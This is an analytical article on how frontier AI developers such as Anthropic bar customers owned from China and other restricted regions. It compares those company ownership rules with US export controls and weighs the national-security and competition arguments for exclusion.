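# Excluding foreign adversary-owned customers from frontier AI: effects on competition and export regulation

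## How frontier AI is sold and how export law sees its customers

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some American companies that build them refuse to sell them to firms whose owners are in China or another country that the United States calls a foreign adversary, wherever those firms do business. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes one such rule in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). The rule is part of the company's own terms of sale. The US government has separate rules on exports, including exports of the chips that AI models run on, and during 2026 it extended them in ways that bring them closer to the companies' policies.

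Company rules and export rules often exclude the same customers, but they differ in what they withhold, how they identify those customers, and what happens to anyone who breaks them.

### Chips, weights and access

Training and running a frontier model takes large numbers of specialised chips. Chip designers such as Nvidia sell these to companies that run data centres, and the seller has little say over what the chips compute after delivery. A developer like Anthropic buys or rents chips rather than selling them, so keeping chips from China is mainly the government's job. The Commerce Department has been widening its controls on chips since October 2022, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

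A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, stored in files. Anyone who has the files and enough chips can run the model, alter it or remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copy. Developers of closed-weight models therefore keep the files private, while developers of open-weight models post them for anyone to download. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration created an export control on certain model weights as part of a larger package, the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 the Commerce Department deleted the entry for weights from its control list.

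Anthropic and other closed-weight developers sell use of their models. A customer's program sends a request over the internet to the developer's interface (the API), the model runs on servers that the developer owns or rents, and only the answer is sent back. The customer pays by the amount processed or by subscription. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that figure for the first half of 2026, up from less than $1.2 billion a year earlier, all of it from metered use and subscriptions. Amazon and Google also resell Anthropic's models through their cloud marketplaces, so excluding a customer works only if the resellers do it too. Whoever sells access can monitor an account and close it, a power that a chip seller gives up.

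Access gives customers one thing of lasting value, the model's outputs. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a weaker model on those of a stronger one. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges. The dispute is over rivals who distill another developer's model without permission.

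Renting computing power is different from buying access to a model. A Chinese company can rent American chips in a Malaysian data centre and use them from a desk in Shenzhen to train its own model, without taking delivery of a chip or using an American model. The Commerce Department's remote access rule of November 19, 2026 addresses this arrangement. It requires a licence for advanced chips when the exporter knows that they will go into a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China and certain other places. The department's export agency, BIS (2026), described the rule as bringing remote use into line with existing controls on physical shipment. The rule still controls chips, so it does not cover a Chinese-owned firm that pays for answers from Claude or GPT.

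### What counts as an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which control exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. Whether an item subject to the EAR needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. The regulations don't cover published information and software, which would seem to include freely downloadable model weights.

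BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR, defines exports, reexports and in-country transfers. If a dealer ships a server full of American chips from California to Kuala Lumpur, that is an export. If the buyer then sends it on to Shenzhen, that is a reexport, and American law still applies because items of American origin remain subject to the EAR wherever they are. If the buyer instead passes it to another company in Malaysia, or keeps it but puts it to a different use, that is an in-country transfer. A server that only passes through Malaysia on its way to China counts as an export to China.

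A deemed export is a release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person within the United States. If a company in California shows controlled source code to an engineer in its own office who is a Chinese citizen on a work visa, BIS treats the disclosure as an export to China. BIS goes by the engineer's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so if she had since become a Canadian, it would be an export to Canada. The rule does not cover object code, the compiled form in which a computer runs a program.

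Selling answers from a model fits none of this very well. BIS long took the view that a company made no export when it hosted software on an American server and let people abroad use it, so long as they could not download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. The law firm Wiley Rein sets out that position in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) traces it to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. The industry has relied on those opinions ever since, although the Commerce Department departed from them in June 2026 with a directive on two of Anthropic's models.

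### Foreign adversaries and Country Group D:5

The American government keeps several lists of countries that it distrusts, and they do not match. As of August 2026, eCFR's *Determination of foreign adversaries* names China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia. It also names the Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro, but not Venezuela itself. The Secretary of Commerce bases the list on intelligence assessments and national security strategies, and can change it immediately, without notice or public comment. The list applies only to a set of rules on foreign information and communications technology in American supply chains, so Commerce wrote it to deal with what comes into the United States.

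For exports, the chip rules rely on Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. BIS takes the list from the State Department, whose version prevails wherever the two differ, according to a note in BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740—Country Groups*. A country's place in D:5 therefore depends on the embargo and involves no separate judgement about AI or computing. For example, the White House lifted the embargo on Cambodia in October 2025, and BIS removed the country from D:5 the following February, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Amends the EAR to Remove Arms Embargo Designation on Cambodia*.

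China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia are on both Commerce's adversary list and D:5. D:5 also includes Belarus, Iraq and Libya, which Commerce does not call adversaries, and it covers the whole of Venezuela. Macau is an adversary as part of China, but BIS lists it separately in the country table, outside D:5, so the chip rules repeatedly use the phrase "D:5 or Macau". They don't need to add Hong Kong because it counts as China for export purposes.

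The Justice Department uses another list for its rules on sensitive personal data, and eCFR's *Determination of Countries of Concern* includes Venezuela on it. Companies are free to ignore the government lists and write their own. Anthropic, for example, works from a list of the countries and regions it supports. The differences hardly affect most of the debate over exclusion, which is about China, because China is on every government list, but they matter a good deal to a seller with a customer in a country that only some lists include, such as Belarus.

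### Location, ownership and headquarters

Suppose a software company in Singapore applies for access to a frontier model. Its staff and servers are in Singapore, but a group based in Shenzhen owns all its shares. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* cites the Financial Times on a growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore used to get around controls and acquire American technology.

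A location test excludes customers based on where they are. The Singapore company passes because Singapore is neither a foreign adversary nor in D:5. An ownership test excludes customers based on who owns them, usually with a threshold of about 50%. The company fails because the Shenzhen group owns all of it. A headquarters test excludes customers based on where they or their ultimate parents have their headquarters. The company fails again because its parent is headquartered in Shenzhen. American chip rules have used a headquarters test since November 2023. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May that an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a subsidiary like this one even if it is outside China. Morrison Foerster reports that since November 2026, advanced chips bound for Singapore have also needed a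 licence because of their destination, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. BIS cited the risk of diversion.

The ownership and headquarters tests usually give the same result, but not always. If American and European funds held most of the shares in the Shenzhen group, a seller who traced ownership up to those funds would clear the Singapore subsidiary, while a seller who asked only where the ultimate parent has its head office would still refuse it. If the group instead sold 60% of the subsidiary to a Singaporean investor, the subsidiary would pass the ownership test, and probably the headquarters test too, provided that the investor now counted as its ultimate parent.

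A seller can apply a location test with little more than an address, but the other two tests require facts about shareholders that a payment card and an internet address do not supply. These facts fall under know-your-customer (KYC) duties, which require a seller to establish who a customer is, who owns it and whether the seller may serve it. BIS's general KYC guidance tells exporters to look for "red flags", because many duties under the EAR depend on what the exporter knows about the end user and the end use. A chip rule in the Federal Register (2026) is more specific. For the licences it covers, the company receiving the chips must screen out unauthorised remote users, and the applicant must list any remote users located in, or with an ultimate parent in, any of eight named places, including Belarus, China and Macau.

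### Terms of service and export rules

A company applies its exclusion rule through its contracts with customers. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, a business customer agrees to follow the company's policy on supported regions and to cooperate with reasonable requests for information to verify its identity. It also agrees not to train competing models on the service or resell it without approval. Anthropic may suspend the account if it reasonably believes the customer has broken these terms, and it may end the contract for any reason on thirty days' notice. Disputes go to private arbitration, in Dublin for customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom and in San Francisco for everyone else. For most claims, the contract caps each side's liability at what the customer paid over the previous twelve months. The most likely penalty for a firm that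 gets around the ownership rule is therefore the loss of its account.

Breaking an export rule is an offence against the state. BIS's *Penalties* gives the maximum criminal sentence as twenty years in prison and a fine of $1 million for each violation. BIS can also impose a civil penalty of $374,474 per violation (the 2025 figure, which rises with inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and it can bar an offender from taking part in exports. In its annual report, BIS reported imposing about $324 million in penalties in 2025, up from roughly $16 million the year before. Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026) reports that Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories, agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million over unlawful exports to China.

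A contract and an export rule also differ in whom they bind and who can grant exceptions, and these differences probably matter more than the size of the penalties. A contract binds only its parties, so when Anthropic turns away the Singapore company, every other developer can still serve it, whereas an export rule would bind all sellers within its reach. Anthropic can also rewrite its terms on thirty days' notice or make an exception for a customer it trusts. Under an export rule, only the government can grant an exception, by issuing a licence. A separate clause in Anthropic's terms forbids customers to provide access to anyone whom American law excludes, so any new export rule on access would also become part of the contract.

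The effects of such exclusions therefore need to be examined in two parts. For competition, the questions are what developers lose by refusing these customers, whether the refusals hold back the firms that lose access, and which rivals pick up the business. For regulation, the question is whether governments are turning a rule that a few companies chose for themselves into export controls and customer-checking duties that every seller must obey.

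## What the companies' ownership rules say

The developers' exclusions began as location tests. Anthropic's March 2024 terms for customers who bought Claude through Vertex, Google's cloud platform, allowed customers and their users to use the models only in countries and regions that Anthropic supported (Anthropic, 2024). A company in Shenzhen could not send requests from its own offices. But the clause restricted only the place of use, so the company could set up a subsidiary in Singapore and open an account there without breaking the clause.

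OpenAI's published rule is still based on location. *Supported countries and territories* lists the places where developers may use OpenAI's API, and China is not among them. According to the help-centre version of the page, any place not listed is unsupported. A customer who uses the API in an unsupported place, or offers others access to it there, risks losing their account.

For a long time many Chinese developers used the API anyway, often through proxy servers. In June 2024 OpenAI told users in China that it would block API traffic from unsupported regions starting July 9. The block was based on where the traffic came from, so it didn't affect a Chinese-owned firm with staff and servers in Singapore. It also didn't bind Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud. Microsoft said at the time that its service to customers in China had not changed.

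### Anthropic's rule of September 4, 2025

Anthropic added an ownership test the following year, after finding that companies from restricted regions were still using its models through subsidiaries incorporated in other countries. Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* quotes Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who works on the AI industry, calling the move the first formal, public prohibition of its kind by a major US AI company. If he was right, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI had no published ownership rule at that point.

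Anthropic argued that governments like China's can force companies they control to share data or help intelligence services, wherever those companies operate. It said such companies could use Claude to build tools for hostile armed forces or distill it to compete with American and allied firms.

The rule's main clause excludes companies and organisations whose ownership structures make them subject to control from a place where Anthropic does not permit its products. Anthropic did not define "control", which lawyers use to mean several things, including a majority of the votes, the power to appoint most of the directors, and enough influence to decide what a company does without either. The clause does tie control to the ownership structure, so on a natural reading, power that comes from a loan doesn't count. For example, it wouldn't count the power a Chinese bank may have over a Singapore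 firm because it lent the firm most of its money, even if that power is great.

Most news reports led with the example. Anthropic wrote that the exclusion "includes" entities more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions. Firms above that threshold are excluded, but the main clause may also exclude firms below it. Anthropic's commercial terms support this reading. They provide that "including" does not limit what it refers to, and that the terms and the policies incorporated in them are the parties' entire understanding. The September announcement is not among the documents they name. A customer with a 45% Chinese owner would probably struggle to hold Anthropic to the 50% threshold.

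Under Anthropic's rule, a customer's eligibility depends on who owns it and where that owner is headquartered. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, has said that global investors hold about 60% of its shares. But its headquarters are in Beijing, so Anthropic's wording excludes ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary.

The owners also have to be companies. In 2025, a stake held by a private citizen in Shanghai, a ministry or a university therefore did not count towards the 50% unless it was held through a company. Such a stake could still matter under the main clause, which does not require owners to be companies.

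Finally, the ownership test applies to owners in "unsupported regions", which is a wider category than foreign adversaries. Some press reports blurred the two, including Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*, which described a ban on firms owned from countries that Anthropic classes as adversarial. But Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?*, which lists the places where people can use the Claude app, omits Ethiopia, Mali and Myanmar as well as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. If the same list governs business customers, a Kenyan company that belongs to an Ethiopian group fails the ownership test, although Ethiopia is not on the Commerce Department's list of adversaries. The app list does include Iraq, which is in Country Group D:5. A customer therefore can't tell from the government's lists whether it passes the test.

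The last element, "regardless of where they operate", closes the gap left by the location test. A Shenzhen group's subsidiary in Singapore, London or California is excluded, just as its parent is. The location test remained in force, so an American carmaker's office in Shanghai was also excluded. The change took effect immediately. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba could be affected.

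### The terms in force since November 12, 2026

Anthropic announced its next revision on October 8, 2026. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules and gives November 12 as the effective date. It refers customers to the Usage Policy for what people may do with Claude and to a separate Supported Regions Policy for who may have access to it.

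Anthropic's regional rule now has more grounds for exclusion. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026), it excludes any entity that is incorporated or headquartered in an unsupported region, or that people or organisations there majority-own or control. Unlike the 2025 announcement, this wording covers owners that are individuals or organisations other than companies. It also makes control a ground in its own right, whereas the 2025 wording referred to control through an ownership structure. This makes the case of the Chinese bank with the large loan harder to decide.

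Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026), a report in a Russian business daily, describes how the policy applies to firms with Russian owners. A firm under direct or indirect Russian majority control is excluded even if it is registered in a third country, whatever the nationality or location of its staff. The policy therefore excludes a Russian-controlled design studio in Berlin with only German employees. Kommersant adds that Anthropic linked the stricter rules to its stock market listing and the need to remove revenue from customers who were breaking the regional policy.

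EconoTimes and Kommersant both report that Anthropic also called the new regional wording a clarification. That is defensible, because the main clause of the 2025 rule was broad enough to cover most of what the new text spells out. A customer who had relied on the rule's 50% example would find it less convincing. For example, a businessman living in Shanghai might personally own 70% of a Singapore firm. Under the 2025 wording, his stake would not have counted towards the 50% threshold because he is not a company, so the firm's exclusion would have depended on how Anthropic read "control". Under the new wording, his majority stake is enough to exclude the firm.

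The other changes that took effect that day matter less for ownership. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) applies to people who use the company's apps, businesses that use its API, customers who get Claude through cloud providers and authorised resellers, and the end users of products with Claude inside them. Rijo (2026) compares this version with the previous one in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* and shows that the earlier text already covered authorised resellers, in vaguer language. Rijo also points out that Anthropic used to act when it learned of a violation and may now act when it suspects one. This change is to the Usage Policy, not the regional rule, and it makes little difference to business customers, because Anthropic could already suspend their accounts on a reasonable belief of a breach.

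EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that individuals in unsupported areas are ineligible to use Claude, and that Anthropic has asked some users for identity documents since April 2026.

### Other developers and the resellers

OpenAI also revised its rules in the same weeks, but it focused on intermediaries. On October 21, 2026, it announced that from November 20 it would review third-party platforms that connect users directly to its models. These include model routers, which pass each request to one of several developers' models, and AI gateways, through which a company manages its staff's access to models. EconoTimes reports that the platforms must meet OpenAI's safeguard requirements and investigate suspected violations. The change gives OpenAI more control over these platforms but adds no ownership test, and a Chinese-owned firm in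 Singapore still passes OpenAI's published country list.

Google has restricted access to its Gemini models by location. In 2025, its list of regions where developers could use the Gemini API left out mainland China.

| Model | Bought from | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Anthropic | Location and ownership, with control as a separate ground since November 2026 |
| Claude | Cloud providers and authorised resellers | The same as for direct customers |
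| GPT | OpenAI | Location |
| GPT | Routers and gateways | Location, and the platform has needed OpenAI's approval since November 20, 2026 |
| GPT | Microsoft's Azure | Microsoft's own policy, under which it continued to serve customers in China after OpenAI's block of July 2024 |
| Gemini | Google | Location (2025) |

Whether a cloud company that resells a model applies the developer's rule depends on the contracts. Anthropic has had its own terms for customers on Google's cloud since at least March 2024, and Outlook Business reported that the 2025 ownership rule also affected customers of third-party clouds. Kommersant describes the current rule in the same way. So a Chinese-owned firm in Singapore that rents servers from Amazon isn't allowed to use Claude on them, but Anthropic's rule doesn't cover the other models that Amazon sells. Microsoft made its own decision in 2024 not to follow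 OpenAI's block.

Anthropic also makes its customers responsible for their own customers. Its commercial terms require a business to keep its "users" within the Supported Regions Policy, and define users as the customers and end users of whatever the business builds on Claude. For example, a locally owned software company in Singapore that sells an accounting tool built on Claude would break its contract with Anthropic if it sold the tool to a Shenzhen-owned firm in the same city. A small software company is unlikely to know who owns such a firm, and it probably has fewer means of finding out than Anthropic does. The commercial terms don't specify how thoroughly it must check.

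### Counting the stakes in a chain of companies

Suppose a company in Shenzhen owns 60% of a Cayman Islands holding company, which owns 60% of a software firm in Singapore. Unrelated Singaporean investors own the other 40% of each. Is the software firm more than 50% owned, indirectly, by a company headquartered in China?

One method is to multiply the stakes (0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36), which gives the parent's share of the Singapore firm's dividends. If the firm pays out $100, the holding company receives $60, and the parent's share of that is $36. By this method, the parent's 36% stake is below the ownership threshold.

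The other method traces control down the ownership chain. With 60% of the votes in the holding company, the parent can choose its directors, who cast all of the holding company's votes in the Singapore software firm. The parent therefore controls 60% of the software firm's votes, which puts the firm above the threshold, even though the parent is entitled to only 36% of the profit.

The gap widens as the chain gets longer. With three links of 60% each, multiplying the stakes gives 21.6%, while the control method still gives 60%. A group could get below 50% under the multiplication method by adding holding companies, without giving up any power over the firm at the bottom.

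Anthropic's 2025 announcement uses the words "directly or indirectly" but gives no method for calculating indirect ownership. Following control is the better reading, since the example illustrates a clause about control. A lawyer for the Singapore firm could answer that Anthropic wrote "owned", and that a 36% stake is not majority ownership. That argument might take the firm outside the example, but not outside the main clause or the November 2026 wording, because the parent plainly controls the firm.

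Multiplication isn't always the more lenient method. In another example, the Shenzhen parent owns 45% of the holding company, and a single Singaporean investor owns the other 55%. The holding company owns 80% of the Singapore firm, and the parent owns the remaining 20% directly. Multiplying along each path and adding the results gives the parent 0.45 × 0.80 + 0.20 = 0.56, which is above the 50% line. Following control counts only the parent's direct 20%, because the Singaporean investor controls the holding company. A firm like this, with mostly Chinese capital but a Singaporean investor in control, might be excluded on the 50% example alone.

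The Cayman Islands are not on Anthropic's list for the Claude app either. If they count as an unsupported region, the Cayman holding company is ineligible because of where it is incorporated. The Singapore firm is then majority-owned by an organisation from an unsupported region, regardless of any ownership in Shenzhen. The same reasoning would exclude any firm with a Cayman parent, including many with no Chinese owners, since investment funds and start-ups across Asia and the United States use Cayman companies for tax and legal convenience. Anthropic is very unlikely to intend that. It may treat the islands as part of the United Kingdom, which is on the list, or consider only where a holding company is really run.

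### Joint ventures, groups of investors and founders

A 50/50 joint venture between the Shenzhen group and a Singaporean partner passes the ownership test, because the Shenzhen side does not own more than 50%. The Commerce Department's suspended Affiliates Rule sets its threshold at 50% or more, so a venture half-owned by a listed company would fail it. Whether the Shenzhen side controls the venture depends on the shareholders' agreement. It probably does if its chairman has the casting vote or if it alone appoints the chief executive. If every important decision needs both partners' consent, each can block the other but neither can direct the firm. Some legal regimes treat a power to block as control, but it is unclear from Anthropic's published wording whether Anthropic does.

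Suppose that three Chinese investment companies own 20%, 20% and 15% of a Singapore start-up, and its Singaporean founders own the rest. None of the three has a majority, but together they own 55%. Anthropic wrote of entities owned by "companies", in the plural, so the natural reading is to add the stakes together, which excludes the start-up. But if the three are rivals that have never voted the same way, nobody in China controls the start-up, and Anthropic's stated worry about control applies only weakly. The plural "regions" suggests that stakes from different countries add up as well, so a start-up owned 30% by a Chinese company and 25% by a Russian one would also be excluded.

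The 2026 revision also changes the result if the investor with 15% is an individual in Shanghai rather than a company. The 2025 example leaves out that stake, so the count is 40% and the start-up passes. The revision includes individuals, which raises the count to 55%.

A founder with few shares but many votes presents the reverse problem. Technology companies often issue their founders a special class of shares with extra votes. Suppose a founder who lives in Shenzhen holds 12% of a Singapore company's shares, with ten votes per share, and outside investors hold the other 88%, with one vote per share. She has 120 votes for every 88 of theirs, or about 58% of the total. Her stake is far below 50%, but the special shares are part of the ownership structure and give her control from Shenzhen, so the main clause of 2025 seems to cover her company. The current wording covers it more clearly,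 because a person in an unsupported region controls the company.

A founder who moves from China to Singapore but keeps her Chinese passport would probably qualify. Anthropic's rule, as EconoTimes reports it, concerns people in unsupported regions, which suggests that it depends on residence rather than citizenship. That would be the opposite of BIS's approach to deemed exports, and it would give founders a fairly easy way to qualify. Anthropic could still decide that a founder who spends half the year in Shenzhen, or whose engineers are all there, runs the company from China and that its real headquarters are there.

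The uncertainty in such cases mostly affects the customer, because Anthropic can end a business contract without giving a reason and so never has to prove that its ownership rule covers a firm. A precise definition would mainly help firms that want to know in advance whether they can build a product on Claude. It would also help the Shenzhen parent arrange its shareholdings to avoid the restriction.

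Ownership can also change over time. A start-up may be 40% Chinese-owned when it signs up and 55% after its next round of investment. The commercial terms do not expressly require it to tell Anthropic that its shareholders have changed. Unless Anthropic asks again, it may keep serving a customer that its rule excludes.

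## The case that exclusion protects an American lead

The argument for refusing Chinese-owned customers wherever they operate rests on four claims: the Chinese state can make these companies help it; access to a frontier model strengthens the companies and, through them, the state; even a temporary American lead in AI is worth protecting; and a seller can start protecting that lead sooner than Congress can. The fullest public statement of the argument is *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), the testimony that Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, gave to a Senate subcommittee in December 2025.

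Most other supporters of denial focus on chips. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Matt Pottinger, an official in the first Trump administration, called for strong export controls in The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Can Keep America’s AI Advantage* (2025). Representative Bill Huizenga, whose article Chhabra cites, wants to close a loophole in chip exports. On model access, the House Foreign Affairs Committee has unanimously approved a bill against distillation, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China. One can accept the case for denying chips but not access, because a buyer can use chips to train its own model, while access supplies only answers. Chhabra himself told the senators that chips and the tools to make them matter most.

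### Legal compulsion

Chhabra cited a cybersecurity law and an intelligence law to support Anthropic's claim that China can compel the companies it controls.

Article 7 of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) provides that "any organization or citizen shall support, assist and cooperate" with state intelligence work. It also requires them to keep what they learn about that work secret. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies demand this help, and Article 10 lets them operate abroad. Anyone who obstructs them risks up to fifteen days' detention under Article 28, or prosecution if the obstruction is a crime. According to the Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, the law codifies existing practice. The state's power over companies therefore probably doesn't depend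 on the law's exact wording.

The law gives companies no grounds to refuse a lawful request. Articles 8 and 19 do require the agencies to act lawfully, respect people's rights and not leak trade secrets, and Article 27 lets companies complain about abuses, but those complaints go to other Chinese authorities.

The law doesn't mention foreign subsidiaries, and a software firm in Singapore is a Singaporean company whoever owns it. But if its parent is in Shenzhen, the agencies can approach the parent, which appoints the subsidiary's directors. This is the best reason to look at a customer's ownership rather than its address.

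Still, the legal duty doesn't match the ownership rule very well. Article 7 also covers citizens, so a Chinese engineer at an American company in California has the same duty on paper. An American carmaker with a factory in Shanghai has staff and property under the Chinese state's control, yet Anthropic will serve its head office in Detroit. The argument therefore also has to assume that Chinese ownership of a company gives the state much more leverage over it than a few employees or a factory would. This is plausible, since a parent company can order its subsidiary to share an account while an engineer would have to steal the login, but it is an assumption about how power works in companies, and Article 7 doesn't establish it.

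The law requires both a games company and a defence supplier to help the state if asked, but they differ in how likely the state is to ask and how much harm would follow. A defence supplier might use Claude on weapons software every day without any compulsion, whereas a studio that uses it to write dialogue has little of military value to hand over except the account itself. The legal duty to help means that the studio poses some risk, but not necessarily a large one.

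Chhabra's testimony gives no example of the state forcing a subsidiary to share its access to Claude. But he described an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, in which Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, against about 30 organisations. The campaign is good evidence that people working for the Chinese state want to use American models, but weaker evidence for an ownership rule, because Chhabra didn't trace the hackers' access to a Chinese-owned customer.

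### What access gives a customer

A Chinese-owned firm with access to Claude can build products on it, use it to write code, or distill it by training another model on its answers. Coding and distillation are the more worrying uses if the aim is to stay ahead in AI. Anthropic argues that Chinese developers use American models both for distillation and to speed up their own AI research. Its terms already forbade customers to train competing models, but under the ownership rule it refuses these firms access without waiting to detect misuse.

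Most companies don't develop frontier models, and a game studio that uses Claude to fix bugs faster does nothing for Chinese AI research. But companies that develop AI can be hard to separate from those that don't. Tencent, one of the world's largest games companies, also develops its own AI models. Code that one of its studios writes with Claude, or answers that the studio saves, could easily reach the AI team.

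Chhabra also argued that American models should not help Chinese platforms win customers around the world. He drew a comparison with 5G telephone networks, where, in his account, the West filled gaps in China's technology and supply chains until Chinese firms, with subsidies, were strong enough to push out their competitors. By this reasoning, even a harmless shopping app is a problem if it makes a Chinese platform more popular abroad.

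This part of the argument is the most open to the charge of self-interest. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Chhabra could still be right, but a policy that protects American market share needs a better security justification than one that keeps tools from an army. The argument also depends on the shopping app having no good substitute for Claude.

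### Screening or a blanket line

Supporters of a blanket line can argue that it is impractical to solve the games company problem by examining each customer and refusing only the dangerous ones, because there are too many to interview about their plans. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) quotes Chhabra as saying that Anthropic was closing accounts involved in distillation at a rate of millions a week.

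The number of those accounts is less relevant than it looks, because most belong to people who hide who they are, and a blanket ownership rule doesn't identify them either. Far fewer companies apply openly, disclose their shareholders and sign a large contract, and Anthropic could review those companies individually.

The secrecy duty in Article 7 provides a better defence of the blanket exclusion. Suppose Anthropic approves the games company after a careful review, and a year later an intelligence agency asks the parent for the games company's login. The company would be legally barred from telling Anthropic about the request. Screening can establish what a customer does today, but not what the state will ask for later. Monitoring the account might reveal a change in use, though probably not if the new user is careful.

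That justifies caution about Chinese-owned customers in general, but it doesn't quite justify refusing them everything. The lead Anthropic wants to protect is at the frontier, so it could keep back its strongest models and sell older or weaker ones to firms that pass a review. This would also fit better with Amodei's January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, which said the purpose of denial was to prevent military dominance, not to deny China the benefits of AI in science and medicine. Chhabra acknowledged that exclusion hurts well-meaning Chinese entrepreneurs and consumers, but he blamed the Communist Party.

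### How much a lead is worth

In his essay on DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, Amodei wrote that if China got millions of advanced chips, both it and the United States would have extremely powerful AI, and that if it didn't, only the United States and its allies would, at least for a while. He thought they could possibly turn this temporary lead into a durable one because AI systems can help make better AI systems. He was more confident about this mechanism by September 2026, when he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build its successors (Amodei, 2026).

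A rival that stays a fixed time behind the leader falls further behind in capability only if progress keeps accelerating. Suppose the leader's models double in capability in twelve months, then in six, then in three, and a rival follows the same path six months behind. The leader's models are about 1.4 times as capable as the rival's after twelve months, twice as capable after eighteen, and 2.8 times as capable after twenty-one. If every doubling took twelve months instead, the ratio would stay at 1.4, so fast progress alone isn't enough. If progress later slows down, the gap shrinks again.

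Real developers don't follow identical paths. Anthropic's *2028* adds that more computing power allows more experiments, which produce better training methods, so a rival with fewer chips would also advance more slowly. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, an analysis of American technology controls from December 2026, treats the effect of self-improving AI as the fundamental question in the debate. It places Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, on the other side, along with others who regard self-improving AI as another step in normal development.

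Amodei sometimes writes as though the lead would be decisive. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared a country without powerful AI, or even one three years behind, to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. But three years is much longer than the lead Anthropic claims or hopes for. Chhabra put the lead at six to nine months in July 2026, and *2028* sets a goal of 12 to 24 months.

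In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a marginal advantage in a frontier model becomes military domination when manufacturing, energy and logistics also matter. Amodei and Chhabra draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts. Chhabra told the senators that China has more than 200 times America's shipbuilding capacity, and Amodei expects that if the two countries were equal in AI, China's industrial base could help it take a commanding lead in everything else. This gives the United States a reason to want an advantage in AI, but it doesn't explain how a marginal one would be enough for military domination.

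Even a lead that isn't decisive can support the case for exclusion. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks. Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in a month than they had in all of 2025. Those bugs stay fixed, so a head start of a few months is valuable even if a Chinese developer catches up on schedule.

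A lead could also give American developers time for safety work. Anthropic argues that developers in a close race will skip precautions, and Amodei wants American companies to slow down without giving up their advantage. Lifland replies in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows, so the United States probably needs an agreement with China. A delay of several months could still reduce some of the risk.

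Almost any loss of sales would be acceptable to protect a decisive lead, but if the lead is only useful, the acceptable loss depends on how many weeks exclusion adds to it. Neither Amodei nor Chhabra gives a figure for the ownership rule alone. Seth reports Chhabra's view that the lead could have been a year to 18 months without distillation, but that estimate covers all distillation, including by developers who lied to get their accounts.

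### Acting before Congress

Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI could go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses" in the years that Congress can take to act. In testimony to the House in June 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) urged Congress to strengthen controls on computing power and restrict exports of certain model weights. Anthropic introduced its ownership rule that September.

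Chip exports illustrate the risk of waiting for government rules. FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), by Jack Burnham, argues that the department left a loophole when it dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025. Until it issued guidance a year later, American firms may have sold large numbers of advanced chips to overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Burnham wants stronger government rules, but his example also supports sellers who refuse such customers voluntarily.

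Comparing companies with Congress favors the companies, however, because government agencies can move much faster than Congress. The Commerce Department needed only a letter to restrict two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. A single company's speed also achieves little if the customer can immediately buy a similar model from a competitor, so acting first makes sense mainly if competitors then do the same.

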